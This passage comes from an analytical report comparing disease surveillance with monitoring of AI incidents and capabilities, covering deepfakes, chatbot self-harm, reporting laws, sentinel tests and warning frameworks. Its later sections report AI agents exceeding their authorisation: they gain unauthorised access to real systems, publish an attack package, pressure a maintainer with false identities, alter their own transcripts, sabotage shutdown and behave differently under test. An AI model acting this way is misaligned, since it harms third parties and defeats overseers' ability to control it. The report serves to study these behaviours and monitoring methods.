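The paper doesn't describe any such panel. It gives no number of experts, no instructions to them and no procedure for settling disagreements. It presents a single reading of the AIID's reports, which leaves out Tesla incidents, because a human was supervising the car, and concentrates on California. The paper assumes that companies rarely make their cars more dangerous, so mileage mostly determines the number of incidents. It then picks out three events: Waymo's first recorded incident in February 2016, Cruise's arrival in June 2022 and Cruise's exit in October 2023.

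Abraham and colleagues say this reading identified two of the most important changes in the data. The matches with the events at Cruise are loose, since the nearest changes that PELT found in the mandatory reports came six months and two months earlier, in December 2021 and August 2023.

Nothing in the paper suggests that the readers were blind to the mandatory reports. They deliberately ignored the companies' own safety reports, but their reading comes after the comparison with California's data and refers to its results. They also did not assign a phase to each month, so there is no kappa for expert judgement to compare with 0.062. They acknowledge that they identified changes in deployment, not in risk.

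Experts would plausibly do better, since anyone who knew that Cruise had stopped driving would not mistake the news coverage for a rise in danger. A fair test would give several experts only the AIID's reports, ask each to label every month, and then compare their labels with the mandatory reports. New York's health officials worked under similar conditions when they rated clusters of emergency visits without knowing which software had found them.

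### Deepfakes and the choice of denominator

People want judgements of this kind about deepfakes (realistic fake images, video or audio). In early 2026, an AIID blog post called deepfake fraud "a default business model". Four days later, The Guardian reported that a "study" had found such fraud on an industrial scale.

Abraham and colleagues analysed 296 deepfake incidents from March 2017 to September 2025. Nobody counts how many deepfakes people make, so they estimated exposure from GitHub, a site where programmers share code and can star projects that interest them. They added up the stars for eight deepfake tools, halving each star's weight every 24 months. They then used a statistical model to predict the number of incidents from the weighted star total, Google searches for "deepfake" and a time trend, and used PELT, an algorithm that detects shifts in a data series, to look for changes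 in the gap between actual and predicted incidents.

Abraham and colleagues place the main change in March 2022, calling the 60 months before it "dormant" and the 43 months from then on "endemic unmitigated". The uncorrected counts did not surge until 2023, so on this account the corrections revealed the shift about a year earlier.

The paper links the change to the mainstream release of two face-swapping tools, Roop and FaceFusion, but this explanation is doubtful. According to the appendix, Roop triggered a "viral explosion" in 2023, at least ten months too late to have caused the change. The appendix gives no release date for FaceFusion.

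The date of the main change is also uncertain. A check that varied how quickly stars lose weight put it in February 2022 with a half-life of 6 or 12 months, and in September 2021 with a half-life of 24 months, even though the March 2022 result also used 24 months. Dividing the series more finely shows two rises, in October 2021 and January 2023, and only the second takes the risk well above its long-run average.

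Deepfake incidents certainly became more common in the AIID, from fewer than one every three months to 6.5 a month after March 2022. It is much less clear what phase they are in. From February to September 2025 there were 13.2 incidents a month, the highest rate in the data, and the paper's methods give those months three different labels:

| Method | Label for February–September 2025 |
|---|---|
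| Three stretches, simplified phases | Endemic, unmitigated |
| Three stretches, all six phases | Endemic, mitigated |
| Five stretches, all six phases | Rare, mitigated |

The last label is possible because the tools had gained so many GitHub stars that incidents per star were back near their long-run average. Stars are a weak denominator because they measure programmers' interest, and someone who pays a website to make a fake video may never visit GitHub.

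Abraham and colleagues also credit an August 2020 TikTok policy with a large, statistically significant fall in risk, which they contrast with the failure of broader measures such as the EU AI Act. They compared the three months before each policy with the three months after. At the average rate for that period, a three-month window would contain fewer than one incident, so one or two reports could have produced the whole effect.

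### A narrower question and permission to abstain

Mengesha and colleagues avoid some of these difficulties by asking narrower questions and accepting that some have no answer yet. An analyst first writes a monitoring question that specifies a subject, an opportunity for harm, a risk event and a timeframe, in the form "Among [subjects] that [have the opportunity], how many [risk events] occur per [period]?" This works like a case definition but also specifies the denominator.

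The analyst then estimates harm and exposure for two periods, using the best of four tiers of evidence:

1. Direct measurement by an authoritative source, such as mandatory crash reports.
2. A combination of indirect sources, such as surveys and company statements.
3. A range supplied by experts.
4. Abstention, if the experts cannot agree or their range spans more than a factor of 100.

The weaker of the two estimates determines how much confidence to place in the result. If both trends are clear enough, the analyst puts the question in one of four categories:

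| | Harm per use falling | Harm per use rising |
|---|---|---|
| Exposure rising | Mitigating | Escalating |
| Exposure falling | Receding | Concentrating |

Stable biases matter less when comparing two periods, so a health department that misses many cases can still follow a trend. But if the share of AI harms that a database records rises from 5% to 10%, perhaps because of a famous lawsuit, a constant amount of harm will appear to double.

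These categories do not measure how much harm is occurring. Harm in a "mitigating" category can be large and growing if use is growing faster.

Mengesha and colleagues examine five questions in detail, classifying two as mitigating and abstaining on the other three. They abstain on data breaches because breaches at large financial organisations fell from 117 to 50 in one set of records while those in the whole financial sector rose from 927 to 1,300, and because attempted attacks could not be counted. They also abstain on deepfake investment scams because nobody knows how many people the scammers approach. Abraham and colleagues, who studied all deepfake incidents, also lacked a denominator but used GitHub stars instead, which seems less safe than abstaining.

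### Chatbots and self-harm

One of the two questions with a classification concerns the number of conversations each year in which US users seek support from a chatbot about suicidal thoughts or self-harm, and the chatbot encourages such thoughts or behaviour or fails to discourage them. Mengesha and colleagues compare 2024 with 2025.

The incident databases give only a minimum count, and it is hard to interpret. A language model searched the AIID and found two matching entries in 2024, each describing one person's suicide. It found 12 in 2025 and estimated that they represented between 10,014 and 110,025 harms. Six of the 12 described individual cases, three described safety tests, and three were composite reports about many people or chatbots. Two of the composites account for nearly the whole total. One was based on an OpenAI statement about how many users showed signs of suicidal thinking.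 That figure measures exposure rather than bad responses, so the estimate of harms appears to include users who belong only in the denominator.

The OECD monitor returned eight matches for 2024 and 77 for 2025. Removing composite reports and duplicates left one individual case in 2024 and three in 2025.

The main estimate combsines indirect sources. It starts with the estimated number of Americans using chatbots each week, which rose from about 34 million in January 2024 to 243 million in December 2025. It multiplies this number by 0.15%, OpenAI's figure for the share of weekly users who show signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. It then applies the rate of undesired responses in such conversations implied by OpenAI's assessments of its models, which was about 60% until July 2025, 20% in August and September, and 8% from October.

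| | 2024 | 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relevant conversations (exposure) | 4 million | 12 million | × 3 |
| Conversations with an undesired response (harm) | 2.4 million | 4 million | × 1.7 |
| Harm per conversation | 60% | 33% | × 0.56 |

Harm rose, but exposure rose faster, so the result is classified as "mitigating". To allow for uncertainty, the researchers ran a simulation that repeatedly drew values for harm and exposure from plausible ranges. It gave a weight of 58.6% to mitigating, 31.6% to unclassifiable and 9.8% to escalating.

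The whole improvement comes from OpenAI's ratings of its own models. The estimate also assumes that every other chatbot improved at the same time and by the same amount. If only ChatGPT had improved, and it had about 60% of users, harm per conversation in 2025 would be about 44% instead of 33%, by a rough calculation. That would still be an improvement, but a considerably smaller one. OpenAI also measured these responses on deliberately challenging conversations, so the absolute numbers of harmful conversations may well be too high.

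The simulation doesn't capture this kind of uncertainty well. It draws harm and exposure independently, even though the researchers calculated harm by multiplying exposure by the share of undesired responses. An error in the number of users would largely cancel out because it affects both, but an error in OpenAI's ratings would not cancel out.

The databases mostly supplied examples and had almost no influence on the result, since even their highest count for 2025 was far below four million. For a common, private harm like this one, Mengesha and colleagues recommend surveys and data from the companies instead.

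### What the law requires companies to report

In both the vehicle and self-harm examples, total harm increased while harm per use appeared to fall. Anyone without exposure data would probably have drawn the wrong conclusion about safety. Current laws on AI incidents will do little to supply that data.

The EU AI Act provides for reports of serious incidents involving high-risk systems and general-purpose models that pose systemic risk. The reports go to different authorities, and Mengesha and colleagues point out that none has a mandate to combine or publish them. California's law on frontier AI, and New York's from 2027, apply to only a handful of developers and cover catastrophic harm, security breaches and loss-of-control events. Neither law requires public disclosure. As of May 2026, Mengesha and colleagues found no other jurisdiction that required reports of AI incidents specifically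 or encouraged voluntary ones.

California's rules for self-driving cars are a better model, because they require each company to report both its collisions and its mileage. Mengesha and colleagues mention no similar duty to report usage in the AI laws. Abraham and colleagues propose reporting deadlines from 24 hours for the most severe incidents to 15 days for the mildest, along with legal protection for companies that disclose near misses. Faster and fuller reports would improve the count of incidents, but regulators would still need usage figures to calculate a rate.

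### Recording routine interactions

An institution could get a denominator by recording every use of AI, whether or not anything goes wrong. *Toward AI epidemiology* (Tempest-Walters, 2026) proposes this for fields such as medicine, law and lending, where experts review a model's advice.

In his example, a loan officer asks a model whether to approve a mortgage, and the model recommends rejecting it because the applicant has a short employment history. Software records the request, the recommendation, the reason and how serious a mistake would be. A second model, the "judge", rates the recommendation high, medium or low on how well it fits the lender's policy, and rates the reason on how well evidence supports it. Here the policy score is good but the evidence score is low, so the software prompts the officer to review the recommendation. The last two of the eight fields record whether the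 officer overrides the model and what replaces its recommendation.

With thousands of such records, a bank could calculate the share of mortgage recommendations that had weak support and compare it across models. Tempest-Walters compares the proposal to the standardisation of cholesterol tests, which had to give consistent results in different laboratories before researchers could reliably link cholesterol to heart disease.

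The evidence so far is slight. In a small test on published conversations, the judge gave the same scores when it rated them a second time, so its scores are consistent, but they may still be wrong. Tempest-Walters cites earlier research in which GPT-4 agreed with human experts 85% of the time when choosing between two answers, compared with 81% agreement among the humans, but that was a different task. He plans to compare the judge with experts and check whether the short records lose important information, using about 500 interactions in each field. Eventually, he plans to study whether low scores predict bad outcomes.

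### Incidents as evidence of a new capability

None of these studies tests whether a monitoring system can detect a new capability. Mengesha and colleagues state that their method will not identify emerging ways AI causes harm, because an analyst has to describe a harm before counting it. Tempest-Walters's judge needs an existing policy and body of evidence to score against, and an unfamiliar use may have neither.

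The deepfake analysis comes closest, because better tools did let more people do something new. But Abraham and colleagues identified the March 2022 change using data through September 2025. The AIID recorded an average of only 0.7 deepfake incidents a month from October 2021 to the end of 2022, so anyone watching at the time would have had very little data. Researchers could test whether the method gives early warning by running it month by month, using only the reports that had arrived by each date, and noting when it first detected a change. Even this would only test detection of a kind of incident that already had a name.

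## Where the comparison between outbreaks and AI capabilities holds and fails

Sentinel and syndromic surveillance help health departments find known and unknown diseases. If AI capabilities resemble diseases in the relevant ways, similar methods should help monitors find known and unknown capabilities. This argument has at least seven premises, and the two monitoring methods depend on them to different degrees.

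| Premise | Sentinel tests | Nonspecific signals |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Unknown causes produce shared signs | Not needed | Essential |
| 2. The baseline is stable | Needed only for the test itself | Essential, unless monitors compare models with one another |
| 3. Cases accumulate | Not needed | Needed wherever monitors count uses or reports |
| 4. Someone can confirm a signal | Essential | Essential |
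| 5. The target does not react to observation | Essential | Helpful |
| 6. An authority can obtain the data | Needs access to the model | Needs usage and operations records |
| 7. Detection comes early enough to act | Essential | Essential |

Sentinel tests depend on fewer premises because testers choose the domain, control the conditions and don't have to wait for anyone to use the model. Monitoring for unexpected abilities also depends on the first three premises, which are among the most doubtful.

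### Shared signs

Many different germs cause fever because fever is the body's reaction, which is much the same for an unfamiliar germ as for a familiar one. AI capabilities trigger no such shared reaction, so a model that has become good at reading X-rays and one that has become good at imitating voices have no common by-product for a monitor to measure.

Users of AI models and the institutions they work in may react to new abilities in a limited number of ways. People who find that a model can do something useful tend to use it for that again, tell others and pay for more use. Institutions that run into problems file complaints, change their rules or block accounts. These reactions could serve as signs of a new ability even when nobody knows which ability caused them.

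*Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation* (Dai, Raji and colleagues, 2025) cites an analysis of posts on a Reddit forum about ChatGPT. Posts about using it for therapy, companionship or emotional support appeared to grow substantially after OpenAI released GPT-4o in May 2024, and an analyst could have noticed the growth almost as it happened. The analysis could not establish whether the new model caused the growth or how many people used ChatGPT this way.

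Unlike patients with a fever, AI users can choose whether to reveal what they have found by talking about it. Dai and colleagues point out that social media favours problems that affect many people and make engaging posts. A fault that affects a small group, or is dull to read about, may leave no trace there. The premise that abilities leave visible traces is therefore most plausible for those that many people use openly, and least plausible for those that people have reason to hide. Diseases can also go unnoticed, as when a person with HIV goes for years without distinctive symptoms.

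### A stable baseline

New York's emergency department system used a two-week baseline, and CDC sets its influenza baseline from three past seasons. Both baselines depend on people's health and habits changing slowly. But AI developers may release several models in a year, and each release can change who uses the product, what it costs and what it can do. New abilities often arrive with a release, which is when the baseline is least reliable. Monitors who waited for usage to settle would lose the first weeks of warning.

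Comparing use of the old and new models over the same period partly separates the effect of a release from the effect of publicity about it. Suppose that, before a release, 10 of every 1,000 conversations involve identifying places in photographs. Two weeks later, the figure is 30 among people using the new model and 15 among people still using the old one. Publicity could explain the increase of 5 among users of the old model, since they have read the same news, but it is less likely to explain the further 15 among users of the new one.

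However, users who switch early may be unusually keen on photographs. A developer could address this by giving the new model to a random group of users first. It could also group similar users and make comparisons within each group. *The Watchtower Imperative* (2026) recommends separate baselines for people at different stages of development, because longer sessions might reflect healthy interest in adults and dependency in adolescents. An average over both groups could hide the adolescents' dependency.

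The Hugging Face intrusion can be compared with the behavior of earlier models, without a count of past intrusions. According to *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* (2026), a commentary from the Institute for Security and Technology, a US think tank, OpenAI disclosed that earlier models had met the same obstacle in the test environment and given up. The comparison shows that something had changed, but it doesn't show by itself that the change was in capability, because a model may give up when it can't continue or when it isn't inclined to.

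Sentinel testers of AI models have an easier task than disease surveillance teams because they can give the same questions to an old and a new model on the same day. Their baseline becomes unreliable mainly when the questions leak into training data or when the test is saturated, meaning that nearly every model answers all the questions correctly.

### Accumulating cases

In an epidemic, a few cases lead to more, and health officials can hope to notice the early ones. With an AI model, every copy has a capability on the day of release, so there is no early stage when only a few copies have it.

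Some outbreaks also begin all at once. In the invented town, everyone who ate the contaminated custard slices was exposed to the germ within a few days, and the outbreak didn't need to spread from person to person. A model release is similar, but the delay between exposure and the first signs is longer and less predictable. The model has the ability from the start, but people have to discover it, and most of them probably learn about it from someone else.

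This delay can give monitors time. Suppose people use a new ability in ten conversations in the first week, and the number doubles each week after that. If the developer examines a random one in 1,000 conversations, the detection formula for sentinel networks gives it a 95% chance of examining at least one that uses the ability by the time there have been about 3,000 of them. The total would reach 3,000 in the ninth week. If the number doubled every day instead, from ten on the first day, the total would reach 3,000 on the ninth day. In either case, whoever examines the conversation must also recognise that it contains something new.

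AI agents could make discovery much faster by sharing what they learn, as OpenAI's agents did before the Hugging Face intrusion. The sudden arrival of a capability is convenient for a sentinel tester, though, because one copy can represent all the others.

### Confirmation

When a laboratory grows *Salmonella* from a patient's stool, doctors have good evidence of what infected the patient. No equivalent test establishes what an AI model can do, because the result depends on how its abilities are elicited. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) describes how a model's abilities can grow after training when a user lets it reason for longer, takes the best of many answers, or connects it to tools and a memory. In Ansari's view, the capability then resides in the surrounding software as much as in the model.

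A checked success shows that a model can do a task, but a failure shows only that it did not do the task with those prompts, tools and budget. If a model fails 300 independent attempts, testers can be 95% confident that its success rate under those conditions is below about 1%. Another 3,000 failures would lower that figure but would not show what the model could do with a better prompt.

Testers have a large advantage over doctors because they can test the same model as often as they like. A patient's infection changes from day to day and eventually ends, while a model stays the same as long as somebody keeps its weights, the numbers that training produced. Two laboratories can examine identical copies, change one tool at a time to see which matters, and test again a year later with a better method. Doctors could not ethically infect the same patient again and again under different conditions.

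The advantage is smaller for outsiders. They lose it when a developer withdraws a model or updates it without notice, and they usually lack it for internal models. With access, they can confirm a narrow claim, such as that a particular model solved certain tasks with certain tools and a certain budget. That is enough to follow up most signals but not to declare a capability absent.

### Reactions to observation

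Unlike an influenza virus, an AI developer has an interest in the test results. If the developer knows what a test contains, it can train a model for those tasks, and the score may rise more than the ability does. An older experiment with a simple video game shows how training can produce this mismatch. Researchers trained an agent on levels where the coin was always at the far right, and it collected the coin reliably. When they moved the coin to the middle, the agent ignored it and continued to the right. Someone who tested the agent only on the original levels would have wrongly concluded that it had learned to seek the coin.

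Models can sometimes recognise a test and behave differently during it, as Tkeshelashvili, Verma and Kelly document in *AI Loss of Control Risk* (2026). A score can therefore be too low as well as too high.

Diseases can escape detection too. In 2006, Swedish laboratories discovered a strain of chlamydia that lacked the DNA that some widely used tests looked for. Infected people tested negative on those tests and went untreated, which helped the strain spread. In early 2003, Chinese officials deliberately concealed the extent of the SARS outbreak. Health surveillance remained useful despite such episodes, partly because officials had other sources of information.

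AI testers can keep some tasks secret and replace them regularly, though this makes results harder to compare over time. They can also check test scores against nonspecific signals. For example, if a model does no better than its predecessor on a test of legal reasoning but many more lawyers start using it, the test is worth re-examining. It is easier to train a model for a hundred known tests than for everything that millions of people might try. A second source helps most when it fails for different reasons from the first, as the coverage calculation for paired systems showed.

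Agents can also tamper with records of use. The agents behind the Hugging Face intrusion altered some transcripts of their own work, so a monitor would want at least one copy of the logs that agents can't edit.

### Access to the data

A health department can usually require doctors to report certain diseases and persuade hospitals to share other records, but no public authority has comparable access to AI usage data. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) lists three kinds of information that monitors use after a model's release: how customers build it into their products and how much they use it, what happens within those products, and what incidents and other effects follow. Developers hold much of the first, the companies selling the products hold much of the second, and the third is scattered among victims, journalists, courts and regulators.

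Current reporting laws do little to bring these together. Abraham and colleagues compared incidents drawn from news reports with California's collision records, and their results suggested that public sources are a poor substitute.

In some respects, though, AI data should be easier to collect than medical data. New York had to receive and standardise files from 39 emergency departments, and still missed some of the city's visits. A large share of AI use passes through a few companies, many of which already keep the necessary records. Ansari examined 20 ways of monitoring, verifying and controlling the use of models, and found that major providers already had working technology for 15 of them. Google keeps prompts and responses for 60 days for certain models on its Vertex AI platform, including some of Anthropic's, regardless of what the model's developer does with its own records.

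An authority could detect many changes from weekly counts by topic, model and country, without reading those conversations. New York's health department worked similarly with age, sex and ZIP code. Companies would have to volunteer the weekly counts, or legislators would have to require them.

Even complete records from the large companies would leave out people who run open-weight models on their own computers. Ansari also finds that none of the 20 methods is adequate against a well-resourced state that runs its own models.

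Companies also miss things in their own data. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) cites research on cloud services for generative AI in which people, rather than automated monitors, reported 38.3% of incidents. These were production incidents, so the figure may not apply to new capabilities, but it suggests that companies with access to the logs still need people who notice something odd and have somewhere to report it.

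Sentinel testers need less. Anyone can pay to test a public model, and only internal models and versions without safeguards require the developer's cooperation.

### Time to act

Early detection is useful only if it leaves enough time to confirm the finding and respond before harm occurs. Suppose the first serious misuse of an ability would occur 30 days after release. If monitors need 20 days to notice the ability and 5 to confirm it, and the developer needs 2 to restrict it, there are 3 days to spare. A 3-day delay at any step would use up that margin.

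Responding to a problem can be faster in AI than in medicine. Developing and distributing a vaccine takes months, whereas a developer can withdraw a model from every customer within days. OpenAI began to withdraw a sycophantic version of GPT-4o three days after completing its release. A developer can't do the same with an open-weight model, because people keep the copies they have downloaded.

Harm from AI can also occur much faster than an investigation. At the end of July 2026, Anthropic reviewed 141,006 of its evaluation runs and found three incidents, the earliest from April, in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real organisations' systems. In one, according to the Institute for Security and Technology, a model published a software package that amounted to an attack. The package was available for about an hour and ran on 15 computers belonging to people unconnected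 to the test. A system that analysed its data once a day, as New York's did, would have raised the alarm after the package was gone.

Only a test before release can give warning before outsiders use a model, and even that would not have helped here, because the incident happened during testing.

### A single secret use

Suppose a company releases a model that, unknown to anyone, can work out a person's secret signing key from a few hundred of their digital signatures. One customer discovers this. She uses the model once to forge a bank's signature, transfers a large sum of money and tells nobody.

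Usage monitoring would almost certainly miss her conversation, which is one of many millions. A program that groups similar conversations would discard it or put it with ordinary questions about mathematics. If the developer examined one conversation in 1,000 at random, it would have a 0.1% chance of including hers. No count would depart from its baseline, and nobody would post about it on social media. The first sign would be the bank's loss, which the bank would probably attribute to a stolen key.

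A sentinel test would do better if cryptography were among the tested domains. Testers would then find the ability before release, however few people later misused it. If they hadn't thought to test cryptography, they would have no chance of finding it. A scientist model used to probe the system could still find the ability if it happened to propose the right sort of task.

The investigation might still go well if somebody at the bank suspected AI. The model would still exist, so testers could try to reproduce the forgery, and the developer might have a record of the conversation. Investigators of a single, fatal infection can be much worse off if nobody kept a specimen.

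Health officials can sometimes act on a single case. One patient with inhalational anthrax is alarming because the disease is normally almost absent and the diagnosis is specific. The forged signature is similarly rare, but it looks exactly like a common crime.

A new ability is less likely to remain secret when more people discover it. If *k* people discover it independently and each makes it public with probability *q*, the chance that at least one does so is 1 − (1 − *q*)^*k*. With *q* at 30%, ten discoverers would give a 97% chance of a public report, compared with 30% for one. If the ability had almost no innocent use and *q* were only 1%, ten discoverers would give a chance of about 10%. The thought experiment is therefore a poor guide to abilities that many people find and enjoy, such as identifying places in photographs, but a much better guide to abilities that are valuable mainly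 to criminals.

### Two rival models

AI monitoring could also follow other models. Regulators monitor medicines after approval, and intelligence agencies use a method called indications and warning to anticipate attacks. The table compares these two models on the same seven premises.

| Premise | Drug-safety monitoring | Indications and warning |
|---|---|---|
| Shared signs | Not needed, because each report names a product | Not needed, because analysts list signs of a particular danger |
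| Stable baseline | Comparison with other products can replace it | Needed, because a common sign is weak evidence |
| Accumulating cases | Usually needed, except for a few grave events | Not needed |
| Confirmation | Possible but often neglected | Depends heavily on analysts' judgement |
| No reaction | Mostly assumed | Not assumed, because adversaries hide their plans |
| Access to data | Needs people who know which product was involved | Needs several sources, some of them private |
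| Time to act | Usually after some people have had the effect | Before the event, if the danger builds up gradually |

### Drug-safety monitoring

A health official who sees an unexplained rise in fever knows the effect and looks for the cause. People who monitor a new medicine know the product and the date it went on sale, and look for effects that the trials missed. AI monitors resemble the second group because they know which model came out and when, and want to learn what it can do.

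Ansari calls drug-safety monitoring the right structural model for monitoring AI capabilities after release, because it tracks the product as people use it. *Exploring the complexities of disproportionality analysis in pharmacovigilance* quotes the standard definition of a drug-safety signal, which covers beneficial as well as harmful effects. A similar system for AI could therefore record surprising successes alongside complaints.

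Doctors, patients and companies send reports of suspected reactions to a central database. The US Vaccine Adverse Event Reporting System, which CDC and the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) run together, is one example. Analysts then look for reactions that make up an unusually large share of the reports about one product. Cutroneo, Sartori and colleagues (2024), in *Conducting and interpreting disproportionality analyses derived from spontaneous reporting systems*, give the formula for a common measure, the proportional reporting ratio:

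PRR = [*a* / (*a* + *b*)] / [*c* / (*c* + *d*)]

Here *a* is the number of reports that link the product to the reaction, and *b* is the number that link it to any other reaction. *c* and *d* are the corresponding numbers for all other products. One common rule flags a signal when the ratio is at least 2, there are at least three reports, and the association is statistically significant.

Suppose an AI reporting system received 800 reports about a new model, and 40 of them (5%) described it identifying places in photographs. Of 9,000 reports about other models, 90 (1%) described the same ability. The new model's share is five times as high, which is a signal. Analysts can calculate this ratio without knowing how many people used the new model. They also need no history for it, so the method avoids much of the trouble with baselines.

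Because the denominator is missing, the ratio measures how often people report something, not how often it happens. The ratio also depends on what else people report. If another 1,200 people complained that the new model flattered them, the same 40 reports would be 2% of the total and the ratio would fall to 2, which is barely a signal, even though the model's use of photographs had not changed.

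Another weakness is that signals are hard to detect when there are few reports. *A Nonparametric Bayesian Local-Global Model for Enhanced Adverse Event Signal Detection* (2025) notes this problem for rare reactions and newer drugs, and the newest AI models would have it too. Cutroneo and colleagues are more encouraging about new drugs, citing an appraisal of signals identified by the FDA that found the method effective for early detection of risks with drugs less than five years on the market. But an AI model may have several successors within five years.

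Analysts sometimes need only one report. Cutroneo and colleagues describe a category of "designated medical events", which are rare, serious and often due to a drug. *The Watchtower Imperative* would apply a similar principle to AI, so that one grave incident could trigger action where many mild ones would not. This would help with a single misuse only if someone connected it to the model. A vaccinated patient usually knows about the vaccine, but the bank in the thought experiment doesn't know that an AI model contributed to its loss.

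Confirmation is a weak point in drug safety as well. *New Adverse Drug Reaction Signals from 2017 to 2021* (Loke, Mattishent and Navaneetharaja, 2024) looked for follow-up research on 56 suspected new reactions to 24 drugs and found no study confirming any of them. A later study of one suspected reaction, miscarriage with antiviral drugs, found no association with adverse birth outcomes. The search covered published research, so regulators or companies may have investigated some of the others privately. Still, collecting signals is evidently easier than resolving them. AI monitors could do better, since they can often test a suspected ability in an afternoon, while a drug study may take years.

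According to *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), anyone setting up such a system would first have to decide which events to report, what information to include, who must or may report, and who receives the results. To find new capabilities, the system would also have to cover events that harmed nobody.

### Indications and warning

Analysts in the United States developed indications and warning during the Cold War to anticipate missile launches and troop movements. They listed what an enemy would probably do before attacking. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues, writing for the Institute for Security and Technology, distinguish an indicator, something to watch for, from an indication, evidence that it is happening. A build-up of fuel near a border could be an indicator, and a photograph of the fuel trucks would be an indication.

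They apply the method to loss of control, a hypothetical state in which people can no longer restrain an AI system or reverse what it does. Their indicators are the seven kinds of behaviour mentioned earlier, such as deception and unauthorised acquisition of resources. They define six levels of warning, from Level 0, with no indications, to Level 5, where control has broken down and corrective measures don't work.

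This approach has two advantages over disease surveillance. It does not require many events, because one well-documented event can be an indication. It also comes from a field in which analysts expect the target to hide. *Signals in the Noise* (2026) argues that serious monitoring for loss of control would need more than public sources, and suggests watching large computing clusters, access to critical infrastructure, and unusual financial activity. Monitoring financial activity might reveal the forged transfer in the thought experiment, but not how the thief did it.

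In August 2026, the Institute for Security and Technology used the levels to assess three sets of incidents. Two were the intrusions involving OpenAI's and Anthropic's models. The third came from AISI, which had recorded 17 unsanctioned actions by agents during its own cyber tests, 15 by a Claude Mythos 5 agent and 2 by GPT-5.6 Sol. In the most serious case, an agent tried to insert malicious code into an open-source project and created false identities to pressure its maintainer, who noticed and refused the code. AISI had permitted internet access and disabled the model developers' cyber safeguards for the tests.

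The think tank assigned the incidents to Level 2, which covers isolated incidents outside research settings. Its schema also allows Level 3 when two or more indicators occur in the same system, and the think tank found three in the AISI case: deception, manipulation and unauthorised acquisition of resources. But all these incidents arose from tests, and the lower levels are meant for research and sporadic events. Another analyst could reasonably have chosen a different level, which makes it hard to use the levels as a baseline over time.

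The indicators have become less informative. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues report that all seven indicators had already appeared by February 2026. They describe early trials by Palisade Research in which OpenAI's o3 model sabotaged a shutdown mechanism in 79 of 100 experiments. When a sign is that common in experiments, an analyst learns very little from seeing it once more. Analysts need to find out whether it is becoming more frequent or more severe, which requires counts, denominators and consistent case definitions, as in epidemiology.

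A graded scale also works best if trouble develops gradually. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Q&A* on its framework says that loss of control happens incrementally, and that a model might withhold information before it actively misleads anyone. This is plausible for a tendency that strengthens over successive models, but less so for a capability that arrives with a single release. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues acknowledge that unforeseen pathways are a critical limitation. They also warn that by Level 4 the systems may already be in wide use, and that AI can act faster than people can respond. RAND's *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* therefore recommends preparing emergency protocols in advance.

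The method is therefore better suited to known dangers than to unknown abilities. In the thought experiment, the model did what its user asked, so it might have shown none of the seven behaviours. Analysts could write a separate list of indicators for the misuse of cryptography, but only after somebody had thought of cryptography as a danger.
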